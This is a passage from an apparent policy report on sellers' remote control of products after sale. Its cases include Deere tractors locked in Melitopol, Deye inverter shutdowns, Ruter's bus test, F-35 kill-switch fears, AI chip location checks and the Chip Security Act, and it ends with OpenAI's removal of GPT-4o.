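Console makers ban machines because of what their owners did with them, while other sellers have disabled machines because of where they were or who had them. Some foreign buyers, mostly public bodies, have changed what they buy because a seller might be able to disable it remotely, even though nobody had yet switched anything off.

### The Melitopol tractors

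In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere dealership owned by Agrotek. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, that the troops first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder. Over the next few weeks they took the rest, 27 machines in all, worth nearly $5 million. Some of the machines went to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, where the dealer's side could track them by GPS to a village. When the thieves tried to start the combines, they found that someone had locked the machines remotely.

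The theft is well documented, but the report that the machines would not start comes from one contact in Melitopol, whom CNN did not name. DW found some support for it. Agrotek had posted about the thefts on Facebook, and the Swedish firm Väderstad, which made some of the stolen equipment, commented there that the machines had been locked remotely. Reports differ on who sent the command, with many headlines crediting Deere and the trade magazine Farm Equipment crediting the dealer. This matters to other owners because many more people could disable a machine if dealers can send the command than if only the maker can.

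People were mostly delighted that the looted machines had been locked. Modern Farmer's *Russian Troops Reportedly Loot $5 Million of Farm Equipment* (2022) included the line "Finally, an ethical use of the Deere security system", a joke for readers who knew about Deere's repair locks. The approval is understandable because the machines were the dealer's own stock, the dealer wanted them locked, and nobody with a right to use them lost anything. Insurers recommend tracking devices on farm machinery for the same reason.

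Others saw the shutdown as a warning that a maker could disable such vehicles for any reason, an argument DW noted. The writer Cory Doctorow, a long-standing critic of Deere, argued that a company that can disable looted machines could also disable farmers' machines, and that a hacker or a hostile government could gain control of the switch. A country that buys most of its combines from one maker could lose much of a harvest that way.

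The lock may not have held for long. CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to get around it, and could also sell the combines for parts. Some American farmers were already using pirated Ukrainian versions of Deere's software to bypass repair restrictions, so people in the region had some of the necessary skills. The lock probably did more to reduce the value of the stolen combines than to disable them permanently.

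### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. In May 2024, Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported that both companies had ways to disable these machines if China invaded Taiwan.

All of this came from anonymous sources. Two said that American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion. Two others said that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could shut the machines down remotely, according to the version in the Bangkok Post. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion. Neither company has publicly confirmed a remote shut-off, although the headline of Evertiq's *ASML*, a trade news item about the Bloomberg story, reads like a company statement.

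ASML might not need a remote shutoff to stop its machines after an invasion of Taiwan. Evertiq pointed out that the machines, which cost over €200 million each, need many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay through an invasion. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. A remote command would mainly stop the machines sooner, on the first day instead of some weeks later.

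Unlike most buyers in this history, TSMC seems to want ASML to be able to disable its machines remotely, because the shutdown would be used against an invader who had seized them. But TSMC would have to trust ASML, and the Dutch and American governments behind it, not to use the shutdown in a lesser dispute, and all of them would have to keep hackers from triggering it. Chinese chipmakers that had bought ASML's older machines also had reason to wonder whether ASML could disable theirs.

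### Deye's solar inverters

Deye is a Chinese maker of inverters, which turn the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current a house uses. It also builds inverters that Sol-Ark, an American company, sells under its own name. According to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, Sol-Ark has had the exclusive right to sell Deye's products in the United States since 2018 and had gone to court to defend it. Other firms were importing Deye-branded inverters and selling them to Americans anyway.

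Around 15 November 2024, some of these imported inverters stopped working. Their screens displayed a message that the device was not permitted in the United States, Britain or Pakistan, with a contact for each country. Many owners did not know they had bought grey-market products, which are genuine but sold outside the maker's approved channels. In *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, a thread on an electricians' forum, the installer solarken reported hearing that some had bought from established American distributors. Another forum member asked, "Do you really own something that the manufacturer can shutdown remotely?"

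Deye said in heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only a few inverters, all in the United States, had shown the message, and that it had not controlled them remotely. Each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorised and shows the warning automatically if the check fails. Deye said the check was for safety, because the inverters lacked certification under UL, the American safety standard, and its distributor contracts forbade selling them in the United States.

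The denial does not rule out post-sale control, because Deye wrote the check and decided which devices would pass it. An inverter that stops after failing that check is under post-sale control as much as one that receives a command, just like the laser cutter that stops when its permit runs out. Inverters that had been running normally also began failing at about the same time, which suggests that Deye had changed something, such as the firmware or a list on its server. A BornCity reader suspected that Deye was using serial numbers and sales lists, but called this an assumption.

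Owners' reports also conflict with Deye's claim that the problem was confined to the United States. BornCity collected reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama. Another reader, a German with a house in Costa Rica, wrote that a European model of the inverter shut down there, cutting off power and running water for 16 days until Deye supplied a code. The reader reported finding different firmware on the inverter afterward. This is one anonymous comment, but the firmware change is more consistent with a shutdown caused by an update than with one caused by a check that had been there all along.

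The safety explanation is partly plausible, since American electrical codes and power companies generally expect certified equipment. But the screen messages mentioned exclusivity agreements, according to EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor that called the shutdowns "unauthorized" and had an interest in doing so. Cutting off a household's electricity without warning also makes the safety explanation less convincing.

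If the aim was to protect Sol-Ark's exclusive territory, the lock stopped homeowners whom a lawsuit probably could not have stopped. The exclusivity agreement bound Deye and Sol-Ark, not homeowners. Under the Supreme Court's earlier Lexmark ruling, a seller's patent rights in a product end when it sells that product, even abroad, so Deye could not have used a patent claim to stop a homeowner from running a genuine imported inverter.

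Owners bore most of the cost. Sol-Ark told heise online that it had no control over Deye's actions and that the on-screen message wrongly implied Sol-Ark would provide warranty service. Sol-Ark offered affected households equivalent inverters at a reduced price until 31 December 2024, so those who accepted still paid for a second inverter. Deye told owners to contact their seller or Deye itself about getting approval. The general warranty that Deye (2025) published the following year excludes hybrid inverters, which also manage a battery, if they are installed in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico or Mexico. Excluding repairs there is a much weaker warning to buyers than stating that the machine may stop working.

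According to BornCity, inverters without an internet connection kept working. One installer on the forum thought none of his Sol-Ark customers had connected theirs, because they didn't care about the feature.

### Ruter's test of Chinese buses

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding region, took two electric buses to an isolated site in the mountains to find out what their makers could do to them remotely. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

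In Ruter's test, the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, but the VDL bus could not. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the manufacturer had direct digital access to each Yutong bus for updates and diagnostics, and that a Romanian SIM card in the bus gave access to the control system for its battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could, in theory, use this access to stop the bus.

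Ruter showed that the manufacturer had access to the buses, but did not claim that anyone had used it to stop one. Møller reported in ScandAsia that Ruter found no evidence of misuse and that the onboard cameras had no internet connection. The Associated Press, in a story in Fortune (2025), went further than Ruter and wrote that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off.

Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports Yutong's position that remote control is technically impossible. The company said that updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, and that it stores European vehicle data in Frankfurt. Ruter's finding about the power supply contradicts the claim that updates affect only those functions. Ruter's account deserves more weight because it examined an actual bus and had no obvious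 reason to invent a problem with its own fleet.

The test is weaker evidence about China than it seems, though. A new bus is more likely to accept remote updates than one built three years earlier, whoever made it, and Ruter did not test a new European bus. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a research institute in Singapore, treated the problem as common to all vehicles with over-the-air (OTA) updates.

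Ruter can cut a bus off completely by removing its SIM card, Bus-News reports, but the bus then stops receiving updates. Ruter planned to add firewalls and to inspect each update before installing it, which is feasible because the bus's critical systems are not closely integrated. It also announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and began working with the Norwegian government on national standards. Movia, a Danish public transport company, and the British government then started looking into their own Yutong buses.

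### Lithuania's law on solar and wind plants

On 12 November 2024, three days before the Deye shutdown, Lithuania's parliament went beyond purchasing rules, voting 79 to 1, with six abstentions, to change the electricity law for solar plants, wind farms and batteries above 100 kilowatts. The Baltic news agency BNS (2024) reported that the Energy Ministry had counted more than 1,000 solar and wind farms of that size, some with remotely controlled Chinese systems.

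Lithuania's law bars companies from countries that its national security strategy lists as threats, including China, from having access that would let them remotely change a plant's output or turn it on or off. New plants had to comply from 1 May 2025 and existing ones by 1 May 2026, according to pv magazine (2024). pv Europe adds that the law doesn't restrict selling or installing Chinese equipment. A plant can keep its Chinese inverters as long as the maker has no access to them except through a third party.

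Lithuania's rule is a more precise remedy than a ban, because it removes remote control and leaves owners with the cheaper hardware. Its weakness is the size threshold, which leaves out household systems. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral in May 2025 quoted experts who thought that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption to Europe's electricity. If each house had 10 kilowatts, 300,000 homes would add up to 3 gigawatts, and none would fall under a rule like Lithuania's. Most of the inverters that Deye's check stopped were household units.

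In the same Reuters report, two unnamed people said that American experts had taken apart Chinese inverters and found communication devices that were missing from the product documents and could let someone bypass a firewall. The two would not name the makers or say how many devices had been found, and the US government had not publicly acknowledged the finding. The Department of Energy said that such functions might have no malicious purpose, but that buyers needed to know about them. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused critics of "distorting and smearing" China's achievements.

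American policy has since become much broader than Lithuania's. In 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve most devices with a radio before they go on sale, added foreign-produced inverters, German as well as Chinese, to its list of equipment that it considers a security risk. It will not approve new models of equipment on that list. According to SunSpec, an industry alliance that sets standards for solar equipment, an inverter generally counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and at least 65 per cent of its components, by cost, are American, a share that rises to 75 per cent in 2029.

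### Buyers who weigh the maker's government

The American printer and console owners sued after they had lost something, and their cases depended on what the seller had told them. Ruter had lost nothing, but it worried that its vehicles might be shut down in a serious conflict between states. Damages won from Yutong a few years later would not help passengers, and Norway could hardly expect a Chinese court to stop the shutdown.

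Public buyers also have to consider who besides the maker could disable a product remotely. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies, so a Yutong executive could sincerely promise never to stop a bus and later be forced to do it. A maker's denial is therefore less useful to a government than to a consumer. China has raised similar suspicions about American products, including Nvidia's H20 chip.

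A large buyer can act on such worries before it signs anything, without proving that a maker has done anything wrong. It can demand a design that works without the maker, test a sample, or buy elsewhere. Florida Power & Light, the state's largest electricity supplier, was trying to use fewer Chinese inverters, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The German solar company 1Komma5 said publicly that it avoids Huawei's.

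That freedom can also shelter domestic industry from competition. The European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC), which represents European makers, campaigned on the risk from Chinese inverters and welcomed Lithuania's law. It also estimated that Chinese inverters handle more than 200 of Europe's 338 gigawatts of solar capacity. Its members would gain from a ban, which is a reason to check its figures but doesn't disprove the risk.

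### The F-35

The governments that bought the F-35, an American stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin, later began to doubt their ally, the United States. In early March 2025 the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. European media were soon discussing whether Washington could also disable exported F-35s, perhaps through something hidden in what Fortune (2025) called the jet's "millions of lines of programming".

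Nobody has produced evidence of a kill switch in the F-35. The Pentagon office that runs the programme said on 18 March, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Lockheed Martin also denied it, and an article on its website traced the idea to an unsubstantiated rumour on social media.

The denial that exported F-35s have a kill switch did not settle much, because the United States has other ways to stop the jets. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains that they depend on maintenance, supply chains and computer networks that Americans control. Without these, a foreign fleet could keep flying for a while but not indefinitely. Jets would soon start to become unusable, and any still flying would be less effective. Pilots also rely on files that describe enemy radars and missiles, and these files go out of date. Israel, the best-known exception, negotiated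 unusual freedom to maintain its jets and add its own systems.

The United States would harm its own interests by using this power. Twenty countries have signed up to the programme, which relied on foreign sales to help lower costs for everyone, and cutting off one ally would give the others a strong reason to leave. This can reassure buyers only as long as Washington cares more about the programme than about the dispute.

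Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, said in March 2025 that the predictability of allies was "a factor to be reckoned with" in choosing a new fighter. Canada began reviewing its $13 billion order for 88 jets, having committed money for only the first 16. In August, Fortune (2025) cited a Reuters report that Canadian defence officials had argued strongly for buying all 88 but had not formally recommended it.

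Their position makes sense even for someone who distrusts Washington. With only 16 F-35s, Canada would still depend on American support for those jets, and would have to pay for a second set of spare parts, training and maintenance for the rest of its fleet. Sweden's Gripen E, a leading alternative, has an American engine, so the United States could also restrict the supply of the engine.

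## Location checks and kill switches for AI chips

Members of Congress and researchers have openly proposed controls that would act on AI chips after their sale. Chip buyers therefore have firmer grounds for concern than buyers of the F-35, who worried about a kill switch that nobody has found.

Most AI chips are graphics processors (GPUs), which companies link by the thousand to train and run AI models. Nvidia sells most of them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China, but smugglers have got many through. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user, and any of them can divert it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the rules, has very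 limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

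### What exists and what is only a design

The proposals differ mainly in what happens to the chip:

| Mechanism | Effect on the chip | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location verification | None, but someone learns roughly where it is | In use on some Nvidia chips |
| Offline licensing | It stops or slows down when its permit runs out | Published designs only |
| Remote disabling | It stops when someone sends a command | No documented example in an AI chip, and Nvidia denies having one |

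A location check becomes a post-sale control only when failing it has a consequence, because the check alone leaves the chip unchanged. Deye's inverters, for instance, checked whether they were authorised and stopped working if they were not.

### Turning a delay into a distance

Ping-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response must come from somewhere close to the server.

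Suppose a data centre in Johor, at the southern end of Malaysia, has bought a restricted chip, and the checker has a server in neighbouring Singapore. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, so the server can identify the individual chip. The exchange takes 6 milliseconds.

The signal made the journey twice, so one direction took at most 3 milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which gives:

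maximum distance = 200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres

Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in empty space, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip could be at most 900 kilometres from Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there. The chip is probably much closer than 600 kilometres, since cables rarely run straight and the equipment at each end needs time to respond.

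The checker learns much less from a slow answer. If the exchange took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away at fibre speed, a range that includes both Johor and much of southern China. The chip might be in China, or the data centre might just have a poor connection. An honest owner can therefore fail the test, which matters when deciding how to respond to a failure.

The test also gets harder near China's borders. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so to rule China out, a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city within about a millisecond. That requires trusted servers close to the data centres. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives the accuracy as about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one building from the next.

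*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged that makers could add timing-based location checks to existing chips through software alone. It estimated that setting them up and running them for several years would cost under $1 million. Satellite positioning is more precise, but the paper considered timing checks harder to falsify and precise enough for export controls.

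### Permits that run out

Offline licensing would give AI chips expiring permits like the laser cutter's, signed by a regulator or the chipmaker. A permit could expire on a set date or after a set amount of use. Staff could load a new one by hand, so the system could also work in a data centre with no outside connection.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described such controls for AI chips in 2024. That year James Petrie published a design that makers could deliver as a firmware update, and concluded from public documents that Nvidia's H100 probably already had the necessary security hardware. If so, a chip sold without such a control could gain one later, once its owner installed the update. Intel On Demand shows that companies can run part of this system commercially, although its licences only unlocked extra features.

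Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless someone renews its permit, so a smuggled chip would eventually fail even if nobody knew where it was. With a ping test, by contrast, a chip that misses a location check keeps working while someone looks into it.

Mistakes by the permit issuer would disrupt honest owners' work. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each with a 30-day permit, and the issuer wrongly rejects one renewal in every 10,000. About one chip would stop each month. Chips in a large training run work in step, so losing one can interrupt the whole job until staff replace it or restart from a saved copy. A dispute between the issuer's government and the customer's could stop all 10,000 chips.

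### Stopping a chip on command

Remote disabling would let someone stop a particular chip, or every chip of one customer, without waiting for a permit to expire. A location check can show BIS that a chip has reached China, where American officials cannot seize it, and a disabling command could then make it useless. This ability to disable chips from afar is the main attraction of a kill switch and the main reason foreign buyers fear one.

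Supporters are usually thinking of stolen or smuggled chips. But a maker would have to build the function into legitimate chips too, since it cannot know at the factory which ones will be stolen or smuggled. Every customer would then depend on whoever controlled the function, including customers in countries whose governments might fall out with Washington. That worry made some F-35 buyers hesitate.

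In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, Nvidia said that its GPUs do not have kill switches and should not have them. It said that its processors run CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as AI, and argued that a built-in control would give hackers a single point to attack. It compared a GPU kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Some American car lenders already have a similar power through starter interrupts, which can stop a car from starting, but their borrowers still owe money on the car, while a data centre has usually paid for its chips.

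Nvidia also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have held keys to the encrypted messages, but researchers found serious flaws in the design and users did not trust it. The comparison works well against a secret means of disabling chips but less well against a ping test, which needs no access to the customer's data and cannot stop a chip from working.

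### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms" in high-performance AI chips before export. These could include periodic check-ins with a server to verify a chip's location. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill also told the department to study further measures, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The obvious way to do that is to disable them.

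Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who has designed computer chips, cosponsors the House version. Shortly before the bill appeared, he told Reuters that regulators should also prevent chips from starting up without proper export licences, which would have been close to offline licensing. The bill required only the location checks.

Later drafts moved further from disabling. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as periodic on-site audits, and the Commerce Department decides which to require. The department has a year instead of 180 days, and can require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. That wording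 would make it hard to require offline licensing, which exists only as a design.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also points to a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch or geofencing (preventing a chip from working outside a permitted area). The clause reassures buyers about this bill, but it does not prohibit kill switches. A maker could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one later.

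Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that the "periodic" inspections should instead be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The deadlines also seem too long to Rehman for a field that changes as quickly as AI, though the law would set only an outer limit, so the department could act sooner.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. By October 2026 the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that senators were considering adding. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip measures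 for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Negotiators had yet to publish a final text, so the treatment of kill switches could still change.

### Whether tracking is feasible

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that ping tests can work at scale because advanced chips already have the security features the tests need. It also says that under the bill, companies would keep the location data, with no live feed to the government, and would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Data centres with no outside connection could use on-site audits instead.

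Chipmakers have resisted the tracking requirements, which the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* likewise argues that the proposal does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. CSIS questioned whether foreign customers would keep trusting American technology if it came with such controls.

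Foster then gave a different account of Nvidia's view. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he told MIT Technology Review about technical discussions in which Nvidia representatives said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the outlet's requests for comment.

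Foster is giving one side of a private conversation, and he wants the bill to pass. But Nvidia's conduct supports his account. Three months before the trade association called tracking potentially infeasible, Nvidia had announced software that could estimate a chip's location. The association could still be partly right, because it is easier for one company to locate cooperative customers' chips than for every chipmaker to do so reliably, by a legal deadline, for chips that have passed through several resellers.

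### What CSET's simulation found

The most detailed assessment comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, known as CSET. In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a comparison of five kinds of checks:

- physical inspections
- inspections by mail
- inspections by video
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, using satellites, the chip's network connections or ping times

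CSET assessed whether each method of checking a chip's location was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping tests met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some were also weak on accuracy or verifiability. CSET recommended that BIS initially accept any method that meets all four, which would in practice give companies two options. The Chip Security Act is looser, since Newsroom America lists a company's own attestation as one possible mechanism.

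CSET compared inspections with ping tests in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping tests did.

That result is stronger than a single estimate because it holds across the range of assumptions CSET tried. It also makes intuitive sense. If one inspection trip cost $10,000, the $1 million estimated earlier for a ping system would pay for 100 visits, while the ping system could check every participating chip daily. But all the scenarios use the same model, so running it 10 million times cannot correct for anything the model leaves out. A field trial with real data centres would be a better test.

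CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine ping tests with a small number of inspections. A slow ping is suspicious but doesn't prove that a chip has been moved. An inspector can follow up by looking for the chip itself.

Feldgoise was cautious about the benefits. Tracking would give BIS leads and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know how many smugglers would give up. The study also counted the chips detected rather than those recovered. Tracking is the more acceptable kind of enforcement for a foreign buyer because investigators look into the supply chain while the chip keeps running.

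### China's objections to the H20

Chinese officials have treated American proposals to track AI chips as a reason to distrust the chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed to meet American export limits. The American government had blocked sales of the H20 to China in April and agreed in July to allow them again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts who had said that Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

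Nvidia published its statement against kill switches five days later, but in August Chinese officials still discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on it. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political tensions eased. It sold about $50 million that quarter.

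The loss had causes other than fear of a kill switch. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and Kress blamed both geopolitics and growing competition in China. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said in July that America was selling China only its fourth-best chips, which reportedly offended Chinese officials.

The case of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip that the United States later allowed into China, suggests that industrial policy mattered a good deal. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had nevertheless each obtained about 10,000, so they plainly wanted the chips and their government was the obstacle.

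The backdoor accusation was still useful to Beijing, and American lawmakers had made it easier to believe. Nvidia could deny that the H20 had a kill switch, but it could not promise that Congress would never require one. A customer deciding whether to build data centres around Nvidia's chips has to consider future laws and firmware as well as the current hardware.

### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory for some

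In December 2025 Nvidia announced the tool now called Fleet Intelligence. A data centre operator installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends information about the GPUs to a service run by Nvidia. Operators can see where their GPUs are, monitor their condition and verify that nobody has tampered with them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool judges location partly from communication delays, like those a ping test measures. Nvidia said the program only reads data and cannot change how a GPU works.

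The tool was free and optional. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. An operator that knowingly held smuggled chips would have had little reason to install it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mostly rent GPUs to AI developers. It said the tool would help them verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Smugglers are thought to have taken more than four times that number into China in two years.

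Nvidia was under heavy pressure at the time. House lawmakers were investigating its business dealings, and Huang was due before the Senate three days later. New BIS rules had also taken effect on 19 November. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, the rules require a licence to ship advanced chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies barred from buying the chips.

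The change fits awkwardly with Nvidia's 2025 statement defending "optional software features, controlled by the user". Fleet Intelligence is still not a kill switch, and Nvidia has been open about the requirement. But consent means less when a company must give it to keep its main supplier. Car buyers with poor credit are in a similar position when a lender requires a starter interrupt as a condition of the loan.

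Businesses have so far reacted more calmly to location checks on AI chips than consumers did to HP's ink updates. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia. The new BIS rules worried Rudometkin, who called them "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks. But he was happy to install Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so would help get sales approved. Resellers like his get access to a market in return, a benefit that printer owners and Sony's customers did not get from their updates.

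### What happens to an owner who refuses

Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and no penalty for refusing. Nothing in its announcement suggests that it would stop or slow down chips that a provider already owns, and it says it has no means of doing so. But according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status.

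For a provider that wants to expand, that may be enough. Nvidia's best chips are often scarce, and a company that loses its partner status could find it harder to get the next generation or to reassure its own customers. A provider that has all the chips it needs has much less to lose. Refusing might also attract attention, since Nvidia says it will keep checking at customers' sites that products are where they should be. US export rules also forbid companies from servicing goods they know were exported illegally.

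This makes the requirement weak against smugglers, who are unlikely to have partner status. It does give established cloud companies more reason not to divert their chips, which are a plausible source for smuggling.

The Chip Security Act could affect chips that have already been sold, because the committee's text covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. An operator could probably keep running an old chip where it is, but might have to add an approved mechanism before reselling it or sending it to another country. The number of existing chips affected would depend on the final wording and on any rules the Commerce Department then wrote.

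### Terms that a mandatory control would need

Most buyers of AI chips are businesses, so the European consumer rules on updates and unfair terms would rarely protect them. Any safeguards would have to be in the sales contract or in the law requiring the control. These need to be much stricter for a control that can stop a chip:

| Issue | Location check | Permit or kill switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
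| Before the sale | Say what data leaves the site, who sees it and how long they keep it | Also say who can stop the chip, and on what grounds |
| After a failed test or missed renewal | Test again, ask the operator, then inspect | Give written notice and time to appeal before anything stops |
| Security | Protect the chips' keys and the location records | Also require more than one organisation to approve a stop |
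| Mistakes | Correct the record | Restore service at once and pay for the lost time |
| Resale | Let the buyer check and transfer the registration | Transfer the right to renew along with the chip |

A failed location check should not trigger an automatic shutdown, because a chip that never moved can still respond slowly. An inspection costs more than a second ping but far less than closing a data centre by mistake. UCITA's 15-day notice rule is a useful precedent for permits and kill switches, and hospitals that run scanners on GPUs would need something like UCITA's exception for public health and safety.

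Contracts should also deal with compensation, since suppliers commonly exclude liability for lost business. If a cloud company rents out 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, a mistaken 48-hour shutdown would cost it $96,000 in rent, not counting customers who leave. Having to pay that sum would give the issuer a reason to check carefully before rejecting a renewal.

Limits on the use of data matter even when the control cannot shut chips down. Data on where a company's GPUs are and how heavily they are used could help Nvidia negotiate prices as well as stop smugglers. A contract could restrict that data to export compliance and have an independent auditor check. Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, also considers companies that rent the GPUs. They have no contract with Nvidia, so they would have to ask their cloud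 provider what the software reports and whether they will hear about changes.

Later updates are probably the hardest issue. A buyer might accept a tool that only reads data and then receive a firmware update that can disable the chip. Courts have been lenient towards sellers whose terms warned that updates might remove functions, as Sony's did. A buyer would therefore need the maker to promise specifically not to add a kill switch without the buyer's new consent, and not to withhold security fixes if the buyer refuses. Publishing the program's code, as Nvidia has done with Fleet Intelligence, lets customers check the part that runs on their own servers, but independent testers would have to examine the firmware.

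The security terms should reflect how much damage a breach could do. Someone who broke into a location service could learn where the chips were, but someone with the keys to a kill switch might stop thousands of data centres at once, including those of hospitals and banks. Splitting control of the switch between, say, the maker and a court would slow legitimate shutdowns, but smuggled chips do not usually need to be stopped within the hour.

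Chips with expiring permits would stop working if the issuer shut down its service, as the laser cutters would, so buyers would also need the issuer to promise permanent permits in that event.

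## Downloaded models and the limits of recall

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model online, or publish them for anyone to download. The developer can withdraw a hosted model without a lock or permit by no longer answering requests. A downloaded model runs on the user's machine without contacting anyone, so it keeps working even if the developer changes its mind about releasing it or goes out of business.

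### The removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for the previous 451 days, from most users' menus. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes release notes that listed it among several models retired at the launch. In *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a user on OpenAI's forum wrote that customer support had confirmed in June that no existing model would be removed.

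Users protested immediately, often in personal terms. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who called the change a bait-and-switch and said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. OpenAI relented within a week. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that the model was back for all paid users, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4o Back For Paid ChatGPT Users* reported a promise to give notice of future removals.

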